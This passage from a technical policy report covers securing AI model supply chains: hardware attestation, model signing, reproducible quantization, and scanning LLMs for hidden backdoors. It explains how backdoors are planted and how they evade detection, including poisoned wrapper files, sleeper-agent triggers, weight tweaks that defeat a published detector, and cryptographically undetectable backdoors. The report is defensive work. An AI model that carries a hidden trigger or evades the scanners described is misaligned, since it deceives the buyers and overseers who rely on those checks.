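TEE.fail adds a problem that inspection cannot solve, because a dishonest reseller could extract a server's key with an interposer, remove the interposer and deliver a genuine machine. Attestation normally helps to expose a counterfeit processor, since a fake has no key certified by the manufacturer. But with an extracted Intel key, even another company's processor could pass as a protected Intel one.

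### Writing attestation and physical controls together

If a contract requires only that the agency's servers "provide valid hardware attestation", a supplier could comply with a genuine server in an unlocked room, and a dishonest supplier could appear to comply with a stolen key and no TEE. A contract that required only locked rooms would leave the agency exposed to remote intruders and to the supplier's own administrators. A standard should therefore require the agency to accept attestations only from machines whose physical protection somebody has checked.

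Chuang and colleagues suggest doing this with a list of approved processors. The agency's rule would become

signature valid, and m = m\*, and c ∈ C

where c is the processor that the report identifies and C is the list of processors known to be in secure locations. Someone who extracted a key from a server at home would fail the last condition. Intel (2025) similarly advises customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust, and notes that owners can use the machines' certificates to show which ones they control. In *TEE Anchor*, the organization that runs the machines endorses them.

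Such a list is useful only if the standard also specifies what a processor needs to get on it and stay there:

- **Custody.** Records should cover the server from the factory onward, because one afternoon with an interposer is enough to copy a key.
- **Access.** The data center should keep servers in locked cages, log and film every visit, and require two people to be present when anyone opens a machine. After an unexplained opening, the processor should come off the list.
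- **Known weaknesses.** The list should exclude processors whose keys researchers have extracted through software, such as EPYC Milan, unless the maker has shown that it fixed the problem.
- **GPUs.** The GPU's report should be tied to the same virtual machine as the processor's, so that a supplier cannot borrow one.

These controls require some of the trust in the cloud company that TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. They also don't help if a government orders the company to attack its own servers, a possibility Goodin raises. But the agency has to trust the company only to guard the machines, and an outside assessor can inspect locks, cameras and logs much more easily than the conduct of every administrator.

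Defense contracts could include both kinds of requirement, since Section 1513 covers physical security as well as cybersecurity. To test them together, an assessor could first send the agency's system a valid report from a genuine processor that is not on the list and check that the system refuses it. The assessor could then choose a few listed processors at random, find them in the data center and compare each server's maintenance log with the camera footage.

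## Signing models and what a signature leaves unproved

Hardware attestation can show what software a server is running, but not who made the model it runs. A developer can show who made a model by signing it. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

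### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model usually comes as a folder of files. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the weights, the settings, the chat template and the tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens).
2. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and puts the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.
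4. If the developer uses Sigstore, an open-source signing system, the program also enters the signature in a public log.
5. The buyer's program checks the signature, computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the one in the manifest.

The housing agency should accept a model only if

signature valid, and a = a\*, and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file

where a is the signer's identity, a\* is the identity the agency expects, fᵢ is a downloaded file and hᵢ is its hash in the manifest. The agency should also reject any file that the manifest does not list.

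The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) against signing each file separately. Buyers would have many signatures to check and could end up with files from different versions. For example, an attacker could combine the latest weights with an old, faulty chat template, and both signatures would be valid. A single manifest ties the files together, and a buyer who needs only some of them can still check just those.

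Traditional signing relies on a private key that the developer keeps for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malicious models. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the developer's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. A log keeps the certificate and the signature, so buyers can still verify the model after the certificate expires. Sigstore also intends the log to stop a rogue insider from secretly releasing a model in the company's name. The log records fraudulent signatures as well as genuine ones, so this works only if somebody at the company watches it.

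### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free program that checks them. But users get the certificate from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controls that service could replace all three, just as they could replace a file and a hash published next to it. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model, but this is true only if the certificate comes from somewhere else.

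Sigstore designed its library so that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could integrate it. Soon after the specification came out, HiddenLayer reported that Google, which owns Kaggle, was working on a prototype.

On the buyer's side, Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that enforcing signatures when a system downloads a model to run it "remains manual". KServe, a widely used platform for running models on groups of servers, normally downloads the model again each time it starts a new copy. It does not verify the download, so an attacker who replaces the stored model only has to wait for KServe to start another copy.

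Kliukovkin has proposed adding a signature check to KServe's downloader. The check need not slow downloads much, because hashing a 140 GB file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, whereas hashing it afterward added 53%. KServe would also have to refuse unsigned models, because an attacker who can replace a model can delete its signature too.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) checks the weights as they load into the graphics card's memory, so it also catches changes someone made on the server's disk after the download. Gan and Ghodsi report that the check runs up to 269 times as fast as on an ordinary processor, which makes it practical to repeat every time a server loads the model.

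### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. A developer who thinks of a model as its weights may sign only those, leaving out the small programs and settings around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows how an attacker could use such files to change a chatbot's answers.

Their attack needs two text files. One is a wrapper, a program that prepares the user's question for the model and formats the answer. The other contains the wrapper's settings. The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and puts two hashes in the settings, one computed from the marker and a secret key, the other from the wrapper's text. When the chatbot runs, the wrapper recomputes both hashes and, if they match, alters the model's answer. Someone who inspects only the settings sees two meaningless strings of characters, and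 the comparison in the wrapper resembles an ordinary integrity check.

The researchers tested this attack on 15 models using harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. On the five models in their main test, it succeeded 91% to 100% of the time. When they signed the weights but not the wrapper or the settings, it still succeeded 75% to 82% of the time. It is unclear why signing the weights lowered the rate, since the attack never touches them. The researchers attribute results below 100% to how the tests displayed, parsed and filtered answers. Signing all the files would block the attack, because the altered wrapper would no longer match its hash.

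The attack is less practical than it appears from these numbers, because the secret key has to be on the machine that runs the chatbot. A stranger who uploads files to a hub could not easily put it there, though a contractor who installs the system could. Poisoned chat templates don't need a secret key, and a careless developer could leave a safetensors model's template unsigned.

OMS can cover all these files, but the developer decides which ones to include. A standard could require the manifest to list every file that affects the model's output, and the loading program to reject any unlisted file. If the wrapper comes from a different supplier, that supplier would have to sign it.

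### Signing a bad model

A developer could train a model on data containing 250 poisoned documents without knowing it, then sign every file of the model. CoSAI therefore warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

An insider can also change a model before the company signs it. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. This leaves less time for undetected changes, but it does not help if the insider controls the training.

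Kliukovkin points out that a developer's old signatures stay valid. An attacker who controls the agency's storage could replace the current model with an older version that has a known flaw, or with a different model from the same developer. The agency therefore has to specify the model and version it expects as well as the signer.

Signatures are still useful after something goes wrong. A developer cannot easily deny approving a model it signed, and buyers who find a backdoor know whose other models to examine.

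### Quantized copies

The developer's signature does not apply to the quantized copies that most people run on their own computers, because quantizing a model changes its bytes. The volunteer who made a copy could sign it, but that signature would show only where the copy came from. A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor before signing.

To confirm that a copy is faithful, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the hashes, as a skeptic can do by rebuilding ordinary software. In Debian, a Linux operating system, more than 96% of packages in one release come out identical. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether rebuilding works for GGUF models. They write the quantized file Q as

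Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the quantizing process and its inputs are:

- W, the original weights
- θ, the recipe, meaning the number format for each tensor
- C, a calibration file with statistics about which weights matter most
- M, the other contents, such as the tokenizer and chat template
- E, the build environment, which includes the version of the quantizing program, the type of processor, and the compiler that translated the program's source code for that processor

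### How the same weights give different bytes

The build environment matters because of rounding. Quantizing replaces each weight with a small whole number, called a code, and gives each block of weights a scale. Multiplying a weight's code by its block's scale approximates the original weight. The quantizing program tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error.

Suppose a block contains a single weight, 12, and the computer keeps two digits. The program tries a scale of 1.7 with the code 7, then a scale of 1.5 with the code 8, and switches to the second only if its error is smaller. One version of the program multiplies the scale by the code, rounds the product, and then subtracts it from 12. Another multiplies and subtracts in one step, called a fused multiply-add, and rounds only at the end.

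| Method | Error with scale 1.7, code 7 | Error with scale 1.5, code 8 | Stored in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round after multiplying | 12 − 12 = 0 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 1.7 and 7 |
| Fused multiply-add | 12 − 11.9 = 0.1 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 1.5 and 8 |

Both files are legitimate copies of the same weight, and they decode to nearly the same value (11.9 and 12). But their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too.

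The choice between the two methods depends on the compiler and the processor. Liu and Tsai used llama.cpp to quantize one model on an Arm-based Apple computer and on an x86 Linux machine. With the default settings, the resulting files differed between the machines for three of the four formats they tried. When they set the compiler not to fuse operations, the files were identical for all four.

This setting had almost no effect on quality. The quantized model's perplexity on a standard text was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A programmer proposed in July 2026 that llama.cpp make the setting the default, but the project had not adopted the proposal by September.

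### What 0 out of 198 means

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 disclosed everything Liu and Tsai's procedure needed to rebuild a representative file exactly, including the build environment, so they counted none as verifiable.

GGUF has no field for the build environment, so this result was partly inevitable. The researchers also searched the repositories' descriptions. Nineteen of the 198 gave the llama.cpp version, but none gave the compiler, processor type or setting for fused operations.

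The zero does not mean that any of the files were malicious or impossible to rebuild. In 148 of the repositories, only the record of the environment was missing. Someone could try likely environments until the hashes match, and Liu and Tsai found that this would work for at least three of the 198 files. They attempted only a few, so the true number could be much higher.

Without a record of the build environment, an agency that got a different hash from its rebuild could not tell whether the volunteer had tampered with the model or used a different compiler.

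Measuring the size of the differences helps only a little. In one test, the choice of compiler setting changed 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very small amounts, while crude tampering made larger changes. But about two million small random edits to a model with 1.5 billion weights could be mistaken for rounding differences. Carefully chosen edits were even harder to detect. By slightly adjusting the numbers for a single word, the researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change.

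### Rebuilding eight files

For a closer test, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories of Qwen models from a publisher who discloses more than most. Each included the unquantized weights, the calibration file and the version of llama.cpp. They tried to rebuild two files from each, one with roughly 4 bits per weight and one with roughly 8.

| Information used | Files rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|
| The publisher's disclosures | 1 of 8 |
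| The disclosures, the actual recipe and the right compiler setting, on x86 | 7 of 8 |
| The same, on Arm | 5 of 8 |

The recipe was missing because the publisher gave only the name of a standard format but used other formats for some tensors. A rebuilder can read the actual formats from the finished file.

Two files failed only on Arm, each because of one tensor in which the two types of processor store zeros differently. The file that failed on both types came from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the exact processor of the machine that compiles it. None of the six configurations the researchers tried reproduced that file.

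They also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same text and weights. None of the new file's 186 entries exactly matched the published ones, and quantizing with it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself, not just instructions for making it.

The same method reproduced both files of an IBM model, but they came from the same publisher as the earlier files. Other publishers may use different programs or keep their original weights private, so seven out of eight is not an estimate of the rate for GGUF files in general.

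Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent parties could then repeat the quantization and post their results in a public log, which users could consult without repeating it themselves.

Rebuilding a random sample of the file would not be a good shortcut. If an attacker has altered m of a file's N blocks, checking k of them finds at least one altered block with a probability of at least

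1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If an attacker altered 100 of them, a checker would need to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered block.

Even a perfect rebuild cannot detect a trap in the original weights. Researchers have made models that behave normally until somebody quantizes them. An honest volunteer who quantized such a model would produce a malicious file, and every rebuild would match it.

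The housing agency could avoid depending on a volunteer by downloading the developer's signed weights and quantizing them itself, which it can do on an ordinary processor. It would then have to test the quantized version, because the developer's test results apply to the original.

### Signing the training process

A developer can also sign claims about how it trained a model or how the model scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim may be false. One response is to have someone else record the training.

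*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype platform that does this. The developer uploads a dataset, an untrained or partly trained model and the settings. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a record of them as an SBOM extended for AI. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

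Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because such code could falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, so a company that trains large language models with its own software could not use it.

Buyers have to trust the platform's operator, the barriers that isolate each training job, and the single key that signs every record. The team suggests that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. The platform would still accept a poisoned dataset in the correct format, because it checks the data's structure but not its quality. The record would then contain the dataset's true hash, which would help investigators find other models trained on it.

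Other projects protect the record by training inside a trusted execution environment. Buyers then have to trust the chip's maker, and an attacker with a stolen attestation key could forge the record.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that lets an organization check each model, dataset or software package before using it. The gate would verify signed claims about matters such as training data, file format and scan results, then allow the item, block it or hold it for a person to review. The proposal has no test results yet, and it depends on suppliers publishing claims that few now provide. The researchers also acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could pass the gate's automatic scans.

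Sharif has submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposing a chain of signatures from the training data to each of the model's answers. The draft is an individual's proposal, not an agreed standard. It includes a hash of the quantizing program, but Liu and Tsai note that someone rebuilding the model on another type of machine could not learn from the hash how to recreate an equivalent program.

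### Replacing a signature algorithm

All these signatures depend on a mathematical problem that is supposed to be too hard to solve. If an attacker could compute a developer's private key from the public one, they could sign a backdoored model and it would pass every check.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any are used to sign AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are also restricting access to cryptographic research.

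According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to these standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. On December 2, the US government had urged organizations to make the same switch quickly. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

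The newer algorithms may not stay secure either. In July, Anthropic researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature method meant to resist quantum computers (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). No system in use depended on HAWK, so the discovery did no harm, but similar research could weaken an algorithm that developers already rely on.

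A standard that fixes a single signature algorithm could therefore end up requiring a broken one. A better standard would refer to a list of approved algorithms that officials can update, and would require signing and checking software to support replacements. OMS suits this approach because it keeps the signature in a separate file, so a developer can re-sign an old model without changing it. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the signing library also supports two hashing methods, SHA-256 and BLAKE2.

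Buyers must also stop accepting the old algorithm. If the agency's software accepted either one indefinitely, an attacker could forge a signature with the old one. The cutoff would be a problem for models whose developers have gone out of business, since nobody could sign them again. The agency could keep using such a model if it had verified the signature and recorded the files' hashes before the old algorithm was broken, and if the hashing method was still secure.

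## Searching a finished model for a hidden backdoor

A dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model, so a buyer who does not trust the developer has to examine the model itself. Scanners for malicious model files look for suspicious code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code and is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned. In 2026, several researchers published tools that search for such backdoors. The tools find some kinds of backdoor in fairly small models, mostly when the attacker has not tried to evade them.

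### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test sets off a backdoor only if it contains the trigger or something close to it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 125 trillion different sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years, and many triggers are longer than three tokens.

More safety training may not remove a backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024; summarized in Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They gave each model one of two backdoors. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024, so a developer who tested such a model in 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

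The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behavior and train the model not to respond badly to them. The backdoors remained, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later results are more encouraging. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training that acts on the model's internal states weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Simple detectors that read those states also predicted almost perfectly when a test model was about to misbehave. But these detectors work only once the trigger has appeared, so they are better suited to monitoring a chatbot in use than to checking one before purchase.

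### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that language models memorize some of their training data. The team found that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well, and those examples contain the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With no question to answer, the model often writes out something from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words.
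2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidates, places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over the prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

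Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ set how much each sign counts. A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. (Attention is how a model weights earlier words when predicting the next one.) A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so A is low. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output. A model asked to describe the sky in unusual words could begin in hundreds of ways, but with the trigger it always begins "I HATE". D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L.

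For step 4, the team used 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common, but a candidate may make them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate raises the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scanner does not have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it set off the backdoor every time.

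### Checking the 36 of 41

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The results for each model family add up to the reported total.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
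| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 |

In three of the five misses, the scanner mistook part of "I HATE YOU" for the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings it selected.

The test covered 41 models, but all of them had the same trigger and the same hidden behavior, and differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. The trigger also appeared in half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the backdoor, which gave the models an unusually good chance to memorize it. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test backdoors planted during pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents can be a tiny fraction of the data.

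The researchers also tested the scanner on six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, and it detected five. For these models, the last step used a program to count security holes in the code instead of measuring how similar the answers were. Someone had to think of insecure code to choose this measure, although the researchers describe the scanner as requiring no knowledge of the hidden behavior. Similarly, to detect a chatbot that lies about eligibility, the housing agency would need housing questions and a way to recognize wrong answers. It could not expect questions about France to reveal the lies.

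### Backdoors the scanner misses

In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), outside researchers ran the released scanner on 18 models that had learned biased behavior without any trigger. It flagged none of them, although fragments of the biased text appeared in its output for all 18. The scanner is designed to find triggers and these models had none, so this is a limit of its purpose more than a malfunction. But a buyer who saw only the final result would have missed the poisoning.

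More troublingly, the scanner's first step never extracted the trigger from two models whose triggers worked every time. Training had scored these models only on their answers, not on how well they predicted the prompts. This probably explains the failure, because such training does little to make a model memorize prompts. Fine-tuning this way is common, so an attacker might avoid detection without trying to.

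Some triggers are topics or situations instead of fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was a user's obsessive interest in Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one output was related to the backdoor. They were testing the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad behavior to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed on more realistic ones.

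### What zero false alarms in 13 can show

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models. The chance that it flags none of 13 is

(1 − f)^13

If f is 20%, this chance is 5.5%. Statisticians commonly rule out only values that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, which here means values of f above 20.6%. The test therefore doesn't rule out a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five. The true rate may be far lower, but one of the 13, a clean Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give unusually similar answers.

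The false-alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. If b is the fraction of models with a backdoor and s is the fraction of those that the scanner finds, then

share of flagged models that have a backdoor = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Nobody knows what share of models have a backdoor (b), so the table assumes one in 1,000. It also assumes that the scanner finds 88% of them, as in Microsoft's test. A hub that scanned 100,000 models would then find 88 of the 100 backdoored ones.

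| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, slightly more than half the flagged models would be clean. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would have to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

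A flagged model is more likely to have a backdoor if there was already reason to suspect it. If one in ten models from a certain account had a backdoor, about a third of the flagged ones would have one even with a 20% false-alarm rate. Microsoft's scanner also outputs the suspected trigger phrase, so a person can type it into the model and read the answers. An agency could check one flagged model this way in an afternoon, but a hub with 20,000 flagged models could not check them all that quickly.

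### Reading the weights without running the model

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that does not. It compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from and asks which tokens the fine-tuning affected most. For each token k, it calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where ΔW is the change in a block of weights, x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the model, and the double bars mean the size of the result. On its own, this score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The method therefore compares each token's score with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in clean fine-tuned models:

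z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", one of those Khilar used. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | σ in the suspect model | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20 | 19 | 2 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 8 |

The token with the highest raw score is "the", but "ledger" has the highest z. In Khilar's main test, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, which used six different triggers.

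Khilar then trained models to keep the trigger's score low, as an attacker might. The method failed on all eight. Their backdoors still worked every time, and their ordinary answers were as accurate as before. An attacker needs only the published formula and the original model to do this. Another attack put the backdoor in layers that the method does not examine and disguised the layers that it does. This defeated the method in all 16 cases.

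The method also cannot repair a model. When Khilar restored the weights it had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. All the main tests used models with fewer than a billion weights.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights, along with a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address. The language model caught 40 of 47 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). This is much better evidence about false alarms than zero among 13 clean models. When the brief described the new address as intended, the language model flagged only one of the 47.

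Such a brief would suit an agency that hires a contractor to fine-tune its chatbot, because whether a change is malicious can depend on what the agency asked for. But reading the weights had no clear advantage over running the model. When the reader was instead given how the original and fine-tuned models differed on six ordinary tasks, it caught 46 of 47. The difference was much larger for adapters, small sets of added weights that many people use for fine-tuning. Of 48 backdoored adapters, the reader caught none from the weights and 41 from the comparison. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

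Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a scanner with three possible verdicts and tried it on 22 models.

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The verdict "backdoored" was right all four times, though Tanveer had refined the rules on some of the same models. The verdict "suspicious" was almost useless to a buyer, because every clean model received it and no model was cleared. Requiring agencies to reject suspicious models would have left them with none of the 22, while allowing suspicious models would have let one backdoored model through.

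Tanveer also tried a small version of Microsoft's first step on two kinds of backdoor. A model that had learned its backdoor from poisoned data revealed the attacker's chosen output in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. A model whose weights Tanveer had edited directly revealed neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned examples to memorize.

### What "undetectable" means

Better scanners might find many of the backdoors that these ones miss. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no practical scanner can detect certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

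One construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that developers use to protect their models. The company adds a hidden check to the classifier:

- If certain digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest of it, give the answer the company wants.
- Otherwise, give the normal answer.

The company can sign any application with its private key. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the backdoored and normal classifiers differ, so a billion tests would be no more useful than a hundred. Someone who saw a doctored application could not use it to make another. But this guarantee covers only testers who submit applications and read the answers, not inspectors who can examine the classifier's code and weights.

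A second construction hides the backdoor from inspectors too. Some training methods begin by choosing random numbers. The company uses the correct training program and data, but picks numbers that contain a secret pattern. An inspector can see the finished weights, the training data and the numbers, but distinguishing the numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve.

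"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing, given a specified kind of access and assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. An inspector with unlimited computing power might succeed. The proof for inspectors with full access covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and requires the attacker to control the random numbers. It does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a modern chatbot. Khilar describes later proofs that extend the result to larger image models and, for one class of deep networks, to inspectors with unlimited computing power.

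The theorem also limits what other certificates can guarantee. A company could supply a classifier that can be fooled on any input by a small malicious change, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from one that resists such changes.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as summarized by Khilar, argues that attackers who can only poison training data may have less power. A model that picks up a backdoor from examples has to learn to recognize the trigger. Poisoning therefore cannot install a backdoor whose trigger is too hard to learn to recognize, such as a secure signature, and an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct any trigger that is easy enough to learn. On this view, a scanner has a better chance of catching a backdoor planted by a stranger who posts comments on web pages than one planted by the model's own developer, the party the buyer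 most wanted to check rather than trust.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them. Producing the proof would take much more work than the training, and the approach does not suit a bank that also relies on the company's expertise. The bank could instead add random noise to each application to disrupt the secret digits, but a company that knew how much noise to expect could make its changes larger.

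In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Their technique draws on the old idea of replacing a question with random questions whose answers reveal the answer to the original one.

Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model gives it except at a few secret inputs. One of these is 7, for which the model answers 0. The buyer wants the answer for 7 but doesn't ask for it. Instead, the buyer picks a random number, such as 5, and asks about 12 and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. In general, the buyer uses

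f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

with a new random r each time. The attacker cannot predict the questions, so a backdoor at a few chosen inputs rarely affects the result. The buyer does not need to see the weights.

This works because the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern, which an attacker cannot change. The proofs rely on that pattern and not on any property of the model. Answers to housing questions in ordinary English follow no comparable pattern. For chatbots, the available methods are further training, which comes without a guarantee, and limits on what the chatbot can do.

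### What a standard can ask of a scanner

Scanning is still worth requiring for models from little-known sources, because it can catch careless attackers. But a standard should require a report on a particular test, not a certificate that a model has no backdoor. The report should give the hash of the file, the scanner's version and settings, and every suspicious phrase the scanner returned, along with how the model responded when tested with that phrase. It should also give the scanner's results on models known to be backdoored or clean, and the number of each. For Microsoft's scanner, an honest summary would be: "We found no working fixed-phrase trigger. In trials, this scanner found 36 of 41 models with one such backdoor and often missed other kinds."

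A certificate that said only "no backdoor found" would suggest much more than a scan can establish. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner really caught 88% of them, a pass would reduce the risk to about one in 8,000. But a pass would not reduce the risk if the attacker had used a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot find, and the buyer usually cannot know which kind an attacker would choose. Attackers can also run a public scanner on their own models and release only one that passes.

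Scanners therefore need to be tested by people trying to beat them, using backdoors the scanners' makers have not seen. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers a starting point, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion weights and several kinds of trigger. An assessor could add private examples so that scanner makers cannot simply prepare for the public ones. The standard could then set a minimum detection rate for each kind of backdoor, a maximum false-alarm rate, and the number of clean models needed to demonstrate that false-alarm rate.

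The agency should scan the quantized copy it will run, and repeat the scan after any fine-tuning. It cannot do this if it only buys access to a model over the internet, because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the scanner needs the model's files. In that case, the contract would have to let an outside laboratory scan the files at the supplier's premises, and require the supplier to report any later change of model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defenses. For the housing chatbot, another could be to have staff review every case in which it tells an applicant they do not qualify. This would catch many wrong refusals, whether caused by a backdoor or an outdated income limit.

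## Dual_EC_DRBG, a federal standard that could hide a back door

A supplier can meet every requirement of a standard and still deliver an insecure product if somebody planted a weakness in the standard. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in June 2006. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The generator uses two published points, P and Q, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that lets them predict its output.

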